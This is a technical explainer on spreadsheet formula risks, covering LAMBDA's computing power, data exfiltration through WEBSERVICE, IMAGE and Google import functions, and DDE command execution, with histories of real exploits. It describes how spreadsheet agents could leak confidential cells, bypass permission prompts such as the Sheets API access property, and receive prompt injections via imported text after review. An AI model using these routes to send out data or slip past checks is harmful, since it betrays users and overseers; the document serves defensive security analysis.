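| `=SCAN(0, {1,2,3,4}, LAMBDA(total, x, total+x))` | 1, 3, 6, 10 |

MAP changes each value separately. REDUCE carries a running result from one value to the next and returns only the final result, while SCAN returns the running result at every stage. BYROW and BYCOL apply a calculation to each whole row or column, and MAKEARRAY builds a new array from a calculation.

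Bartholomew reports that writing complicated recursive formulas was for a while "something of an art form", and that the helper functions have since largely replaced it. These functions are easier to get right because the author doesn't need to pass a function to itself or write a stopping condition, since the repetition stops at the end of the array.

SCAN also solved a problem with running balances. If a business has a net cash flow of −30,000 in February and −14,750 in March, its balance is −30,000 and then −44,750, and each balance depends on the one before. A formula that returns all the balances as one array cannot refer to an earlier item in its own result, since Excel treats that as a circular reference. SCAN avoids this by passing the previous balance to the LAMBDA as an argument.

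LAMBDAs can also take other LAMBDAs as arguments, which makes serious programs possible. Bartholomew simulated an overhead crane carrying a freight container, using a standard numerical method for equations of motion. One function holds the crane's equations, another applies one step of the method to whatever equations it receives, and a generalized version of SCAN repeats that step over time. Bartholomew then used Excel's Solver to find control settings that left the container hanging still at the end of the movement.

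Google Sheets has a different limit that affects long arrays. According to sheets.wiki, it allows each cell 2,000,000 function calls, and every operation inside the LAMBDA counts toward that limit for every item. Adding a value to itself uses three calls, one for the addition and one for each mention of the value, so MAP can do this for 666,664 items before it fails. Because the limit applies to each cell separately, a user can often get around it by splitting the work between two cells.

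Recursion is still necessary despite the helper functions, because the size of the array fixes their number of repetitions before the calculation starts. To count Collatz steps with REDUCE instead of recursion, an author would have to guess the maximum number of steps, say 1,000, and write a LAMBDA that stops changing the count once the number reaches 1. If the guess is too low, the result is wrong.

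### Is the formula language Turing complete?

Jones stated when announcing LAMBDA that it makes the formula language Turing complete, and Microsoft Research repeated this in January 2021. The claim holds if memory and time are unlimited, because a recursive LAMBDA can simulate any Turing machine. Its four parameters can be the machine's state, the symbol under the head, and the tape to the left and right of the head, with each half of the tape stored as text. Each call looks up the current state and symbol in the machine's table, works out the new values and passes them to the next call. When the table has no entry, the function returns the tape.

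Microsoft Research objected that the grid limits how many steps Hermans and van Berkel's machine can run. If the claim of Turing completeness is about Excel the program, that objection also applies to LAMBDA. The recursive Turing machine just described has four parameters, so by ICAEW's rule it would have stopped after about 200 steps in 2021, and under the later limit it would stop after about 3,300. The row-based machine can run for about a million steps. Every real computer also has finite memory, so if such limits ruled out Turing completeness, no programming language on any computer would be Turing complete.

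The term therefore has to describe the language apart from any implementation's limits. Microsoft multiplied Excel's recursion limit by 16 without changing what a LAMBDA means. In a spreadsheet component that MESCIUS sells to software developers, the maximum recursion depth depends on the user's web browser.

The two constructions still behave differently when the limits are relaxed. After Microsoft enlarged the stack, existing recursive formulas could run further without being edited. If Microsoft added a million rows to the grid, the machine in rows would run no further until someone filled its formulas into the new rows. Its program has to grow with the length of the run, while a recursive LAMBDA stays the same length. The term usually means that a single program of fixed length can run for as long as necessary, and in that sense Microsoft Research is right.

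Tyszkiewicz counts filling as running the program, and by that measure a few formulas were already universal before LAMBDA existed. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the user's dragging is part of the program or part of running it. Jones acknowledges that users could already imitate a loop to some extent with circular references, by changing how Excel recalculates, but says this was never part of the formula language.

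For spreadsheet agents, a recursive LAMBDA is smaller and more convenient than the older constructions, which need thousands of cells or iterative calculation. It fits in one cell and, as Hatmaker notes, does not affect other formulas.

### Computing power and the power to affect things

Turing completeness concerns only what a formula can compute, so it doesn't give the formula a way to delete a file or send a message. A LAMBDA combines functions that the host application already has, and its side effects are those of the functions inside it. The Collatz counter contains only IF, MOD and arithmetic, so it can only return a number and use up processing time. Calling a LAMBDA that contains WEBSERVICE can contact a server, just as using WEBSERVICE directly in a cell can.

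But computing power does affect how a formula can use the side effects available to it. A function that fetches something from the internet needs a web address, and a formula can calculate that address. It can assemble the address from fragments or decode it from a column of numbers, and it can include the contents of other cells in it. It can also calculate whether to make the request. Someone who reads the formula may see that it could contact a server but not be able to tell which server, what data it would send or when.

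INDIRECT causes the same difficulty when a formula reads cells. In an example from Microsoft Research, a formula joins "A9" and "9" so that INDIRECT refers to cell A99. A tool that searches formulas for addresses would miss A99, though a person can still work it out by reading the formula. With LAMBDA, a recursion thousands of calls deep could produce the address, and the formula could switch to a different cell when a number elsewhere in the workbook changes.

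Testing the formula helps only partly, because Excel skips the unused branch of an IF. A request in that branch never happens while the condition is false. A formula that checks the date or a customer's name can return a harmless value throughout a test, then behave differently a month later for another user.

No automatic checker can determine, for every formula, whether it will ever reach a particular function call. This follows from Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. In practice, spreadsheet applications cut off long calculations, so a checker could in principle run each formula until the cutoff, but it would have to repeat this for every combination of values the cells might contain.

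Much of this was possible before LAMBDA, since IF, INDIRECT and the joining of text are all much older. LAMBDA lets a short formula carry out a long calculation to produce a web address or a cell reference, and lets that formula be stored outside the cell that uses it. A cell might contain only a call to a function named TIDYNAME, with the calculation itself in the name's definition. Excel's Evaluate command lets a user watch a formula being worked out piece by piece, but according to Microsoft, it returns the result of a LAMBDA immediately and users cannot step into the function. LAMBDA also needs no macros, so it still works when an organization blocks them.

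Leaving aside Excel's older macro language, a formula cannot build a function call out of text. INDIRECT can turn text into a cell reference, but not into a call to WEBSERVICE. The name of the function that contacts the server therefore has to be written out in a cell or a definition. A reviewer can find out whether the formulas can fetch anything by listing every function in the cells and the defined names, including hidden names, even if it is impossible to say what the formulas will fetch. Google Sheets makes a similar check when a user imports named functions from another file, and warns the user if one of them uses an outside source, for example through IMAGE, regardless of what else the function computes.

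## Formulas that contact the internet

WEBSERVICE is one of a few functions that fetch data from outside the workbook, such as an exchange rate, a company logo or a table on a web page.

### How fetching also sends

A workbook that converts invoices into euros might hold a currency code in B2 and use a formula in C2 to fetch the current rate. The formula appends the code to the web address of a rate service and passes the result to WEBSERVICE. If B2 contains USD, the address might end in "currency=USD". WEBSERVICE then sends an HTTP GET request, the kind a browser sends when someone opens a page. The server reads the code from the address and returns the rate.

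The formula sent the content of B2 because the server needed it to find the right rate. It would also send a salary or a password if B2 contained one, whether or not the server returned anything useful. Web servers commonly log each address requested, along with the time and the sender's IP address, which identifies an internet connection. Whoever runs the server can read the log later. *CellShock*, a report by the security company PromptArmor, includes a server log with revenue projections and operating margins that arrived in the address of a picture.

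Excel can send a request even if nobody edits the formula. In the earlier three-cell example, typing 15 into A1 changed C1 from 25 to 35. If D1 contained a WEBSERVICE formula with a URL that includes the value of C1, the same edit would make Excel send 35 to the server. An agent that writes only plain numbers can therefore trigger a request if the sheet already contains such a formula.

HYPERLINK is different because it sends nothing until someone clicks the link it displays. The link's address can also contain cell contents, and its label can be any text, so a cell that displays "Open invoice" could have the invoice's contents in its address. Excel asks the user to confirm before opening the link, although Comparitech expects most people to disregard the warning in a file they trust.

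### Excel

Two Excel functions, WEBSERVICE and IMAGE, can contact a server that the formula's author chooses. STOCKHISTORY and linked data types contact data services that Microsoft provides. Excel stores data connections in the workbook separately from its formulas.

| Feature | What goes in | What comes back | When it repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEBSERVICE | A web address | Text | When Excel recalculates the formula |
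| IMAGE | A web address | A picture | When Excel recalculates the formula |
| STOCKHISTORY | A stock symbol and dates | A table of prices | When its inputs change; on opening if it uses TODAY |
| Linked data types | Text, such as a company name | A record with many fields | Every five minutes, on opening or manually |
| Data connections | A stored query | Data from a database, file or cloud service | Manually, on opening or at a set interval |

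WEBSERVICE accepts addresses on the internet or on an organization's internal network, according to Microsoft's *WEBSERVICE function*. It relies on Windows features, so it returns no results on a Mac even where Excel lists it. It doesn't refresh on a timer, but a formula that combines it with a volatile function such as NOW can send a new request at every recalculation.

The request comes from the user's computer, which may be able to reach internal services that outsiders can't. A formula written by an outsider could query one of those services and send the answer to a server on the internet in a second request.

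A request from the user's computer also reveals the user's IP address. Dutch police used this after taking over Hansa, a drug marketplace on the anonymity network Tor. Comparitech reports that they replaced a downloadable list of purchases with a spreadsheet file that sent the user's IP address to a police server. The file caught 64 sellers. Tor hides a user's IP address from the websites they visit, but a spreadsheet program doesn't normally send its requests through Tor.

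IMAGE is more widely available than WEBSERVICE because it also works on Macs and phones. Desktop Excel again sends the request from the user's machine. Microsoft's *IMAGE function* says that the address must begin with https and that images behind a login don't appear. Excel also blocks addresses that redirect to another server. This makes it harder to disguise a request to an unknown server as a request to a familiar one, but it doesn't stop a formula from naming the unknown server directly.

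STOCKHISTORY takes a stock symbol, a start date and optionally an end date, and returns daily, weekly or monthly prices. A formula could put other text in place of the symbol, but the text would go to the data service, not to a server chosen by the formula's author. Microsoft's *STOCKHISTORY function* explains that a formula combining it with TODAY fetches new data whenever someone opens the workbook, if automatic calculation is on.

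Linked data types turn text into a record from an online source such as Bing. If A1 contains a company's stock symbol and the user converts it to the Stocks type, another cell can read a field from it with =A1.[52 week high]. The conversion also creates an external data connection in the workbook. According to Microsoft's *Linked data types FAQ and tips*, when a user enters text at the end of a list of linked data types, Excel automatically tries to match and convert it.

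Stock quotes originally changed only when the user refreshed them. Reineke (2022), from Microsoft's Excel team, announced that quotes would refresh by default when the file opens and every five minutes after that. The refresh runs in the background, and Microsoft's *Automatically refresh linked data types* warns that Undo can't bring the old data back. A valuation can therefore change while an agent is working on it, without any edit to the workbook.

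Data connections can do more damage because they may use the login details of whoever opens the file. Microsoft's *Block or unblock external content in Office documents* describes an attacker who can't access a database but emails a workbook to someone who can. If the connection runs when the recipient opens the workbook, it can read or change the data with the recipient's permissions.

Users can set a connection to refresh when the workbook opens or every few minutes. The query may also be stored in a separate connection file, and Microsoft's *Refresh an external data connection in Excel* warns that someone who replaces this file can substitute a query that collects confidential information. An agent that can only edit cells can't create a data connection, but one that produces whole workbook files may be able to include one.

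### Google Sheets

Google Sheets has more functions for reading the web than Excel does, and they return data already split into cells.

| Function | What goes in | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| IMPORTDATA | The address of a CSV or tab-separated file | The file's contents |
| IMPORTXML | An address and an XPath query | The matching parts of the page |
| IMPORTHTML | An address and the position of a table or list | That table or list |
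| IMPORTFEED | The address of a news feed | Its items, newest first |
| IMPORTRANGE | The address of another Google spreadsheet and a range | The cells in that range |
| IMAGE | The address of a picture | The picture |

XPath is a notation for selecting parts of a structured page. In an example from Google's *IMPORTXML*, a short XPath query extracts every link from Wikipedia's article on the Moon landing. The function can take both the address and the query from other cells, so an agent can change what the function requests by editing a cell that contains only text.

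Google's servers send the requests these formulas make, so the website sees Google's IP address and not the user's. The requests can't normally reach a company's internal network. Disconnecting an agent's machine from the internet doesn't stop them if the agent can still edit the spreadsheet through Google's service. A filter on the outgoing traffic from a user's laptop would also miss them.

Google's *Learn more about Import functions* states that IMPORTDATA, IMPORTHTML and IMPORTXML check for updates every hour while the document is open, even if nobody edits it. Reloading the document doesn't trigger a check, but overwriting a cell with the same formula does. An agent that overwrites a block of these formulas with identical ones can therefore repeat every request they make.

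A change in the address also causes a new request. To limit the traffic, Google doesn't let import functions depend on NOW, RAND or RANDBETWEEN, even indirectly, but it allows TODAY, which changes once a day. For the IMAGE function, the restriction applies only to the base of the address, according to Google's *IMAGE* documentation, so the rest can apparently change more often.

Google also limits how many requests the functions can make, and counts them across all the open documents that one person created. A collaborator's edits can count against the creator's quota. An agent that keeps changing a cell used in a web address could therefore disrupt imports in the creator's other spreadsheets, including ones the agent may not be able to open.

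IMPORTRANGE copies data from one spreadsheet into another and has its own permission system. The first time a spreadsheet imports from another, a user with access to the source has to approve the connection. After that, according to Google's *IMPORTRANGE*, any editor of the receiving spreadsheet can import from any part of the source. If a finance manager connects a department's budget to the payroll spreadsheet to show total salary costs, anyone who can edit the budget, or an agent working for them, can also import individual salaries. The connection lasts until the person who approved it loses access to the source.

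Edits to a source spreadsheet spread to the spreadsheets that import from it. If spreadsheet B imports from A, and C imports from B, any update to A makes B and C reload. IMPORTRANGE also checks for updates every hour while the document is open. An agent that changes one number in A can therefore alter results in C, even without permission to edit C or any indication that C exists.

### LibreOffice and the 2018 file leak

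LibreOffice's *WEBSERVICE* describes a function, available since version 4.2, that takes a web address and returns the content found there. LibreOffice runs on the user's computer, so the request comes from that computer, and Calc can send it again when it recalculates the formula.

Earlier versions also accepted the address of a file on the user's own disk. LibreOffice's *CVE-2018-6871*, a security notice announced on February 9, 2018, explains how an attacker could exploit this. A WEBSERVICE formula in a document first copied a local file's contents into the sheet without warning the user. Other formulas then built a web address containing those contents and sent them to the attacker's server. The victim only had to open the document, which didn't need to contain a macro or any existing data.

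LibreOffice fixed the flaw in versions 5.4.5 and 6.0.1, and the function now makes only web requests. Excel's WEBSERVICE likewise returns an error for a local file address.

The Linux company Red Hat and the US National Vulnerability Database rated the flaw very differently. Red Hat's *CVE-2018-6871* lists the company's own score of 4.7 out of 10 next to the database's 9.8. Red Hat classed the attack as local and highly complex, while the database classed it as a simple attack over a network. Both "local" and "network" have some basis, since the formula runs on the victim's computer but its author can be anywhere.

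### How much one request can carry

Excel limits a WEBSERVICE address to 2,048 characters. If the server's name and the other fixed parts use 48, 2,000 are left for data. Some characters take up more space because an address can't contain them directly. Excel's ENCODEURL function replaces a space with the three characters %20, an accented é with six characters, and most Chinese characters with nine each.

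| Data | Length after encoding | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-digit card number | 16 | 1 |
| A full Excel cell of unaccented letters and digits | 32,767 | 17 |
| 1,000 customers at 40 characters each | 40,000 | 20 |
| A full Excel cell of Chinese characters | 294,903 | 148 |
| 100,000 records at 100 characters each | 10,000,000 | 5,000 |

The full cells in the table hold 32,767 characters, the maximum Microsoft allows. When the data needs more than one request, each formula can take the next slice of the text, or a LAMBDA can process the slices from a single cell.

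An address pasted directly into an IMAGE formula can have only 255 characters, which leaves room for about five of those customers. Microsoft's workaround is to put the address in another cell and refer to it, so the limit is easy to avoid.

Stealing a large database through web addresses would take thousands of requests and leave an obvious trail in any network log. If the recipient already has access to a Google spreadsheet, IMPORTRANGE can transfer up to 10 megabytes per request, enough for the 10 million characters in the last row of the table. But the most sensitive items in a workbook, such as a password or next quarter's profit, are often short enough to fit in a single web request.

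A request can convey information even when its address contains no cell contents. For example, a formula might contact a server only if the company's cash balance is negative. The server's owner would learn that the balance is negative when the request arrives, but a filter that searches addresses for confidential text would find none.

### Results that depend on an outside server

The server's answer also affects the workbook. If the rate service returns 0.95 instead of 0.90, every invoice converted with that rate changes, along with the totals and any decision based on them. The server's owner can do this on purpose, for example by returning correct values while someone is testing the workbook and different ones later, or by giving different answers to different users.

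WEBSERVICE can return up to 32,767 characters, about 16 times as many as the longest URL it accepts. Other formulas can use this text as input. For example, if the server returns a cell address such as D7, INDIRECT could look up that cell and another formula could send its contents in a second request. The server's owner can choose a different cell by changing the response. INDIRECT is volatile in Excel, so the second formula would also run again whenever Excel recalculates.

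With this arrangement, someone outside the organization can control part of a workbook's behavior without access to the file. They can only choose among actions that the workbook's formulas already make possible, because the host application treats the server's response as a value and does not run any text in it that looks like a formula.

Imported text can also carry a prompt injection to a spreadsheet agent. An import function may fetch that text an hour after a reviewer has checked the workbook and found nothing suspicious, so checking the cell values once is not enough if any of them come from outside the workbook.

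### Excel's warnings

Excel's settings for external content are in the Trust Center, under its options. By default, Excel disables data connections when a user opens a workbook and displays a bar with an Enable Content button. According to Microsoft, Excel also warns users by default when they create a new data connection or linked data type, and before it automatically updates links to other workbooks. Users can turn each of these features off completely or allow it without warnings, unless an administrator has fixed the setting. Dynamic Data Exchange has separate settings.

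The setting for linked data types also covers IMAGE. When the setting blocks a picture, the cell shows #BLOCKED!. WEBSERVICE does not appear by name in any of the settings, so turning off linked data types may not disable it.

Excel skips the checks for files in a trusted location, which is a folder that the user or an administrator has marked as safe. Microsoft recommends moving a trustworthy file there instead of weakening the settings for every workbook. This is reasonable if the file doesn't change. If an agent later adds an IMAGE formula, Excel skips the checks for that formula too, even though it wasn't in the file when someone decided to trust it.

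PromptArmor found in November 2025 that Excel displayed no warning in a workbook created on the user's own computer. The tester opened a blank workbook, entered a financial model and pasted in outside data. As soon as an IMAGE formula was added, Excel contacted the server in the formula's URL. According to PromptArmor, Excel also displays no warning if the user has marked the document or its location as trusted, or has enabled linked data types, either for the current session or permanently.

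This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that Excel warns users by default whenever they create a linked data type. The difference might be partly due to the platform. PromptArmor's attack avoided ENCODEURL because Excel for Mac doesn't have it, and Microsoft's page on the defaults doesn't list the Mac versions of Excel.

A more general explanation is that these warnings mainly protect people from files made by someone else. A workbook the user has just created has no suspicious sender or download history, and a formula typed into it looks like the user's own work. Excel can't detect from these signals that the text came from a web page or that an agent wrote the formula. Workbooks in which people keep their own confidential figures may therefore have the weakest protection.

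### Google's permission prompt

Google Sheets blocks external requests until someone allows them. *Google Sheets API* (Poehnelt, 2024) quotes the warning: "Some formulas are trying to send and receive data from external parties." This wording is unusually clear that a function that fetches data can also send it. The warning applies to IMAGE and all the import functions except IMPORTRANGE, which has the separate prompt described above.

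The prompt appears once per spreadsheet. After any editor clicks "Allow access", the other editors no longer see the prompt. The permission also covers other formulas and other servers. If a colleague allowed access last year so that a logo would appear, an IMPORTXML formula added today can contact a different server without a new prompt.

Withdrawing the permission is difficult. Google tells users to restore a version from before the prompt, add the import formula again so that the prompt reappears, and then remove the formulas. Users may have to give up months of other edits or copy them across by hand.

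Programs can also grant this permission. The prompt caused problems for developers whose software produced reports containing images, so Google added a property to the Sheets API that allows external access. It is off by default, but if a program turns it on before adding any formulas, users never see the warning. An agent with general access to the Sheets API can give itself permission this way in a single request, though an agent whose only tool writes to cells can't.

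Administrators on some of Google's business and education plans have a stricter option: they can restrict Sheets and Apps Script, Google's scripting language, to a list of approved addresses. Google (2024) announced this option in July of that year, giving data exfiltration as the reason. Without such a list, a spreadsheet that has permission can contact any address. According to pub.dev's reference page *importFunctionsExternalUrlAccessAllowed property*, the API property is always true when an administrator has turned on the list, so the list seems to replace the permission prompt.

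The list can contain up to 1,000 entries, according to Google's *Allow only certain external connections for Apps Script and Sheets*. An entry can cover a whole site or only the pages under one path, and a wildcard can cover all of a site's subdomains. Administrators can see the addresses that Sheets and Apps Script contacted over the past six months. If an address contained cell contents, this log can help them work out afterward what data left the organization.

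## Formulas that start other programs

For many years, a formula in Excel for Windows could start another program on the user's computer. It used Dynamic Data Exchange (DDE), a method for passing data between Windows programs that dates from 1987, according to Cybereason's *Leveraging Excel DDE for lateral movement via DCOM*. Excel still supports DDE, but Microsoft now disables program launches through it by default. A few other functions can run compiled code or work with files, though most no longer work in an ordinary cell.

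### What a DDE formula asks for

Suppose a trader wants an Excel sheet to show live prices from a market data program on the same computer. In DDE, the program that requests data is the client and the one that supplies it is the server, so Excel is the client. DDE could once connect programs on different computers, but Microsoft's *About Network DDE* lists that feature as unsupported, and the feature's functions have done nothing since Windows Vista.

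The formula names an application, a topic and an item:

| Part | What it identifies | For a stock price | For a cell in another workbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The program that has the data | The market data program | Excel |
| Topic | A subject or file the program knows | A stock exchange | The workbook and sheet |
| Item | One piece of data | A stock symbol | The cell's address |

In Excel, the author writes the three parts in that order, separated by punctuation marks, as Microsoft's *Defining DDE Formulas in an Excel Cell* described in 1994. OpenOffice Calc uses a function instead. In an example from OpenOffice's *DDE function*, the application is OpenOffice itself, the topic is a spreadsheet file and the item is cell C7 on the file's first sheet. The formula returns the content of C7 and updates whenever C7 changes.

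To evaluate a DDE formula, Excel first has to find the server, a step Microsoft calls "server lookup". Microsoft's *Using Dynamic Data Exchange* explains that a client usually broadcasts the application and topic names to the other programs running on the computer. If a program recognizes both names, it answers, and Excel requests the item. The server can supply the item once or keep sending new values. A new value can trigger recalculation, including of any WEBSERVICE formula that depends on it, without an edit to the workbook.

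If the trader has forgotten to open the market data program, nothing answers the broadcast. Under older settings, Excel then offered to start the program. Microsoft calls this "server launch". Excel could get the program's name from the formula, because the application part is usually the program's file name without .exe, according to Microsoft's *DDE Function*.

The program named in the formula didn't have to be a DDE server. An attacker could name the Windows command interpreter, which runs typed commands, and put a command where the topic belongs. The item hardly mattered, since the interpreter had no data to return. The cell would show an error, but by then the command had run with the user's permissions.

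The security company 0patch examined the same behavior in Word and called this the point where "a feature turns into a vulnerability". The named program could be a malicious file on a USB drive or a network, or an otherwise harmless program that does damage when given the wrong instructions.

### The warnings

Excel displayed one warning before it loaded the external data and another before it started the program, according to Dark Reading's *New Exploit for Microsoft Excel Power Query*. The second warning defaulted to No.

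Kettle (2014), in *Comma Separated Vulnerabilities*, objected that both warnings told users to refuse if they didn't trust the file's source. A manager who has exported a list of orders from the company's website will probably trust it, even though customers typed some of the text in it. The second warning at least displayed the program's name, and Smith (2016), in *From CSV to CMD to qwerty*, thought an attentive user might become suspicious on seeing CMD.EXE, the file name of the command interpreter. In Word, attackers could change the warning's wording to hide the name.

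Files from the internet or email attachments usually open in Protected View, a read-only mode, so the victim also had to enable editing first. A workbook created on the user's own computer doesn't, so if an agent had written a DDE formula into one, the user would have had one fewer chance to stop it.

Smith found that a DDE formula tended to run with less effort from the victim in a CSV file than in an Excel workbook, where the user often had to click into the cell first. The command seemed to run in a minimized window that closed when it finished, so a user who had clicked through the warnings might notice nothing else.

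### From demonstrations to attacks

Kettle published the technique on August 29, 2014. The flaw was worse in OpenOffice and LibreOffice than in Excel, because if the formula was in a CSV file, the command ran before the warning appeared. Kettle's company had told the developers on July 9. LibreOffice fixed the flaw the next day, and OpenOffice fixed it on August 21.

Smith showed in 2016 that an attacker could use one ordinary command to get data for guessing a user's password. While testing a company's internal web application, Smith stored a DDE formula that would end up in an exported file. The formula made the victim's computer connect to a shared folder on a workstation Smith controlled. Windows tried to log in to the folder and sent a value calculated from the user's password. An attacker who records this value can test guesses against it on another computer until one matches. Smith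 already knew the password of the machine used as the victim, but the attack required no malware on it.

In May 2016, SensePost's *PowerShell, C-Sharp and DDE The Power Within* combined a DDE formula in Excel with a Windows flaw that gave programs higher permissions. A formula run by an ordinary user could then lead to a program running with permissions the user didn't have.

The following year, Stalmans and El-Sherei (2017) of SensePost applied the technique to Word in *Macro-less Code Exec in MSWord*. They put the DDE request in a field, a placeholder whose content Word can update when the document opens. They reported this to Microsoft on August 23, and the company reproduced it the same day. On September 26, Microsoft replied that this was a feature and that it would consider a change in the next version but take no further action. The researchers published their findings on October 9.

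Attackers began using the method almost immediately. According to a rough timeline in AskWoody's *Microsoft releases a Security Advisory about the DDEAUTO fandango*, the criminal group FIN7 was using it by October 11, and attackers' use of it surged from October 13. The Russia-linked espionage group Fancy Bear, also known as APT28, was using it by October 25. Its documents referred to a recent terrorist attack in New York and a military exercise, and installed malware that gathered information about the victim's computer. SecurityWeek reported that criminals also used DDE to spread the Locky ransomware.

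These campaigns used Word documents rather than spreadsheet formulas, but victims had to click through similar warnings. Duncan (2017), in *Hancitor malspam uses DDE attack*, judged DDE somewhat less effective than malicious macros for this reason. The senders of the Hancitor malware nevertheless switched from macros to DDE on October 16. Many companies filtered out email attachments containing macros, and DDE had the advantage of not being a macro. Stalmans and El-Sherei had already reported "great success" getting Excel files past such filters.

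### How Microsoft changed the defaults

Microsoft (2017) published its first security advisory on these attacks on November 8 but left DDE on. It noted that attackers had to persuade the victim to leave Protected View and accept at least one more prompt, and it recommended that users turn off automatic link updates. In Excel, this meant data might go out of date until someone updated it by hand. Microsoft also explained that Excel depended on DDE to open documents, which may be one reason it didn't remove the feature.

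The advisory also suggested a defense that didn't depend on DDE settings, a Windows 10 security feature that could stop Office programs from starting any other program. It blocks the launch whether the request comes from a formula, a field or a macro.

A month later, Microsoft (2017) issued advisory ADV170021 and began changing the programs themselves:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 12, 2017 | An update turns off DDE in all supported versions of Word |
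| January 9, 2018 | Excel gets separate switches for server lookup and server launch, but both stay on |
| August 13, 2019 | Microsoft announces that Excel for Office 365 has server launch off by default from version 1902 |
| January 11, 2022 | An update turns off server launch by default in all supported versions of Excel |

Some Excel users therefore waited four years longer than Word users for a safe default. Between 2018 and 2019, organizations had to set the switches themselves. Meni Farjon of the email security company Mimecast told Dark Reading that probably few had done so.

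The switches could be bypassed too, by embedding an Excel sheet in a document for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. The researcher Matt Nelson published this method in January 2018, a few hours after the security blogger 0xdeadbeefjerky (2018) described the switches. OneNote documents from the internet also didn't open in Protected View.

In *Certain Dynamic Data Exchange features will be removed in April 2025* (2024), Microsoft announced that it would delete the disabled features from Word, so that no setting could restore them. In Excel, users can still turn on server launch.

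### What a DDE formula can do now

By default, Excel can look up servers that are already running but can't launch new ones, according to Microsoft's *Manage DDE and OLE activation security settings in Excel*. Launching also requires lookup, as STIG Viewer's *V 223313* (2026), a configuration rule for US defense computers, explains. This gives three possibilities:

| Server lookup | Server launch | What a DDE formula can do |
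|---|---|---|
| On | Off (the default) | Request data from a program that is already running |
| On | On | Also start a program, if the user accepts the prompts |
| Off | On or off | Neither |

With the default settings, a DDE formula can still read the trader's prices while the market data program is open. Another formula could then put those prices in a web address and send them to a server. But a DDE formula can only request data, so a workbook needs a macro to send a command to a running program.

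Microsoft offers a ready-made policy called "DDE Block" that turns off both lookup and launch. *Security Baseline for M365 Apps for enterprise v2512* (Munck, 2026) lists it separately from the settings that should cause no trouble, because it can disrupt work in some organizations. Companies that depend on live data feeds therefore have a reason to leave lookup on.

A computer can also be less secure than the default. According to Tenable's *Ensure 'Don't allow Dynamic Data Exchange (DDE) server launch in Excel'*, users can turn DDE server launch back on unless a policy prevents it. If an administrator turns it on by policy, users may be unable to turn it off.

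Microsoft states that the January 2022 update didn't affect users who had already configured the DDE settings. This could matter to an organization that set the launch setting to 0 in 2018. At the time, 0 left Excel's behavior unchanged, but it now turns server launch on.

Excel 2010 never received the safer default because Microsoft stopped supporting it in October 2020. It can still offer to start a program unless someone has used the 2018 switch.

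An agent that only edits cells can't change these settings or be sure how other people have set theirs. A workbook containing a DDE formula might do nothing on the computer where the agent wrote it but display a launch prompt on a colleague's older machine.

*Comma Separated Vulnerabilities* (Karl, Bettels and colleagues, 2025) compared spreadsheet programs, including Google Sheets, LibreOffice and Excel for the web, and found that only desktop Excel on Windows could run commands from a formula.

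### When Excel runs on a server

Sometimes a server opens the file instead of a person. PortSwigger's *Web servers are vulnerable to spreadsheet-based attacks, new research indicates* reports on two web applications that turned uploaded spreadsheets into images by opening them in Excel on a Windows server. Jake Miller, a tester at the security company Bishop Fox, first uploaded a sheet containing the NOW function. The image showed the current time, so Excel had evaluated the formula on the server.

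Miller then uploaded a DDE formula, gained control of the server, and used its cloud credentials to take over other machines. The second application's server blocked the usual kind of outgoing connection, so Miller's first attempt failed. A later attempt succeeded by hiding the traffic in DNS lookups, the requests computers make to find a website's address.

Excel's warnings work only if someone is at the screen to read them. Software that automates Excel has to suppress or answer these dialogs, or its work would stop. A service that lets agents calculate or display workbooks in Excel on a Windows server would have the same weakness if Excel's server launch setting were on. The formula would then run with the server's permissions, which may give access to far more data than one user's account does.

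### CALL, REGISTER.ID and RTD

DDE was at least visible to the user, but an older function, CALL, could run code from a cell without any warning. CALL runs a procedure in a dynamic link library (DLL), a file of compiled code that other programs can load. One harmless use is to get the number of milliseconds since Windows started.

In December 1998, Microsoft (1998) released a patch for Excel 97 that disabled the CALL function on worksheets. Until then, CALL worked in both macros and worksheets, but Excel warned users only about macros. An attacker could make the function run when the victim opened the workbook or after some later event. CALL did no harm by itself, so the attacker needed a harmful DLL for it to run. Excel 2000 came with CALL disabled on worksheets, where it always returns FALSE, according to Microsoft's *XL2000* (2003).

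Microsoft treated CALL more strictly than it later treated DDE. It disabled CALL on worksheets although nobody had reported an attack. In 2017, during a wave of attacks on Word users, it left Excel's ability to start programs through DDE turned on. The difference makes some sense because CALL gave no warning and few people used it on worksheets, while many businesses relied on DDE.

REGISTER.ID had a similar problem. It returns an internal number for a DLL, and loads the DLL first if Excel hasn't already done so. Microsoft (2000) warned that loading a malicious DLL this way could run code with all the user's permissions. The DLL could be on the user's computer or in a shared network folder. An agent limited to editing cells couldn't create the DLL, but it could point a formula at one that somebody else had put there. Microsoft's patch disabled REGISTER.ID on every worksheet in Excel 97 and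 Excel 2000.

Microsoft's current documentation contradicts this. *REGISTER.ID function* states that the function can be used on worksheets and lists Microsoft 365 among the versions it covers. The page may be out of date, or Microsoft may have restored the function with new safeguards. Some of the documentation is clearly old. *Using the CALL and REGISTER functions* still gives an example of CALL in a worksheet formula, although *CALL function* says that CALL is available only on macro sheets. Until someone tests REGISTER.ID in a current version, a cautious reviewer should assume it works.

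RTD (real-time data) is the newer way to bring live feeds into Excel, and it works in an ordinary cell. The formula names a software component, optionally names the computer that should run it, and includes one or more text strings that describe the data. Excel starts the component, which notifies Excel when a new value is available.

An RTD component is also compiled code and can do whatever its developer programmed it to do. But someone must have installed it and registered it with Windows, so a formula can't use RTD to run an arbitrary command. The main risk, as with STOCKHISTORY, is that a formula passes confidential text in place of a stock symbol and the component forwards it to the data provider.

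### Excel 4.0 macro sheets

CALL still works on a macro sheet, which looks like a worksheet but runs its cells as a program. Macro sheets hold Excel 4.0 macros, also called XLM, which Microsoft introduced in 1992, according to ThreatDown's *Microsoft is now disabling Excel 4.0 macros by default*. The commands look like ordinary formulas, but Excel runs them in order down a column, and they can change things outside their own cells.

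Some of these commands work with files. FOPEN opens a file, FREAD and FREADLN read from it, FWRITE and FWRITELN write to it, and FILE.DELETE deletes it. EXEC starts another program. Excel rejects all of them if someone types them into an ordinary worksheet cell, so an agent that can only edit those cells can't use them to read or write files.

In July 2021, Microsoft added a setting to restrict Excel 4.0 macros, and it later turned them off by default. The change reached the main release of Microsoft 365 in October 2021, but Microsoft did not expect it to reach the slowest update channel for businesses until July 2022. A stricter policy lets administrators block the macros completely, even in new files.

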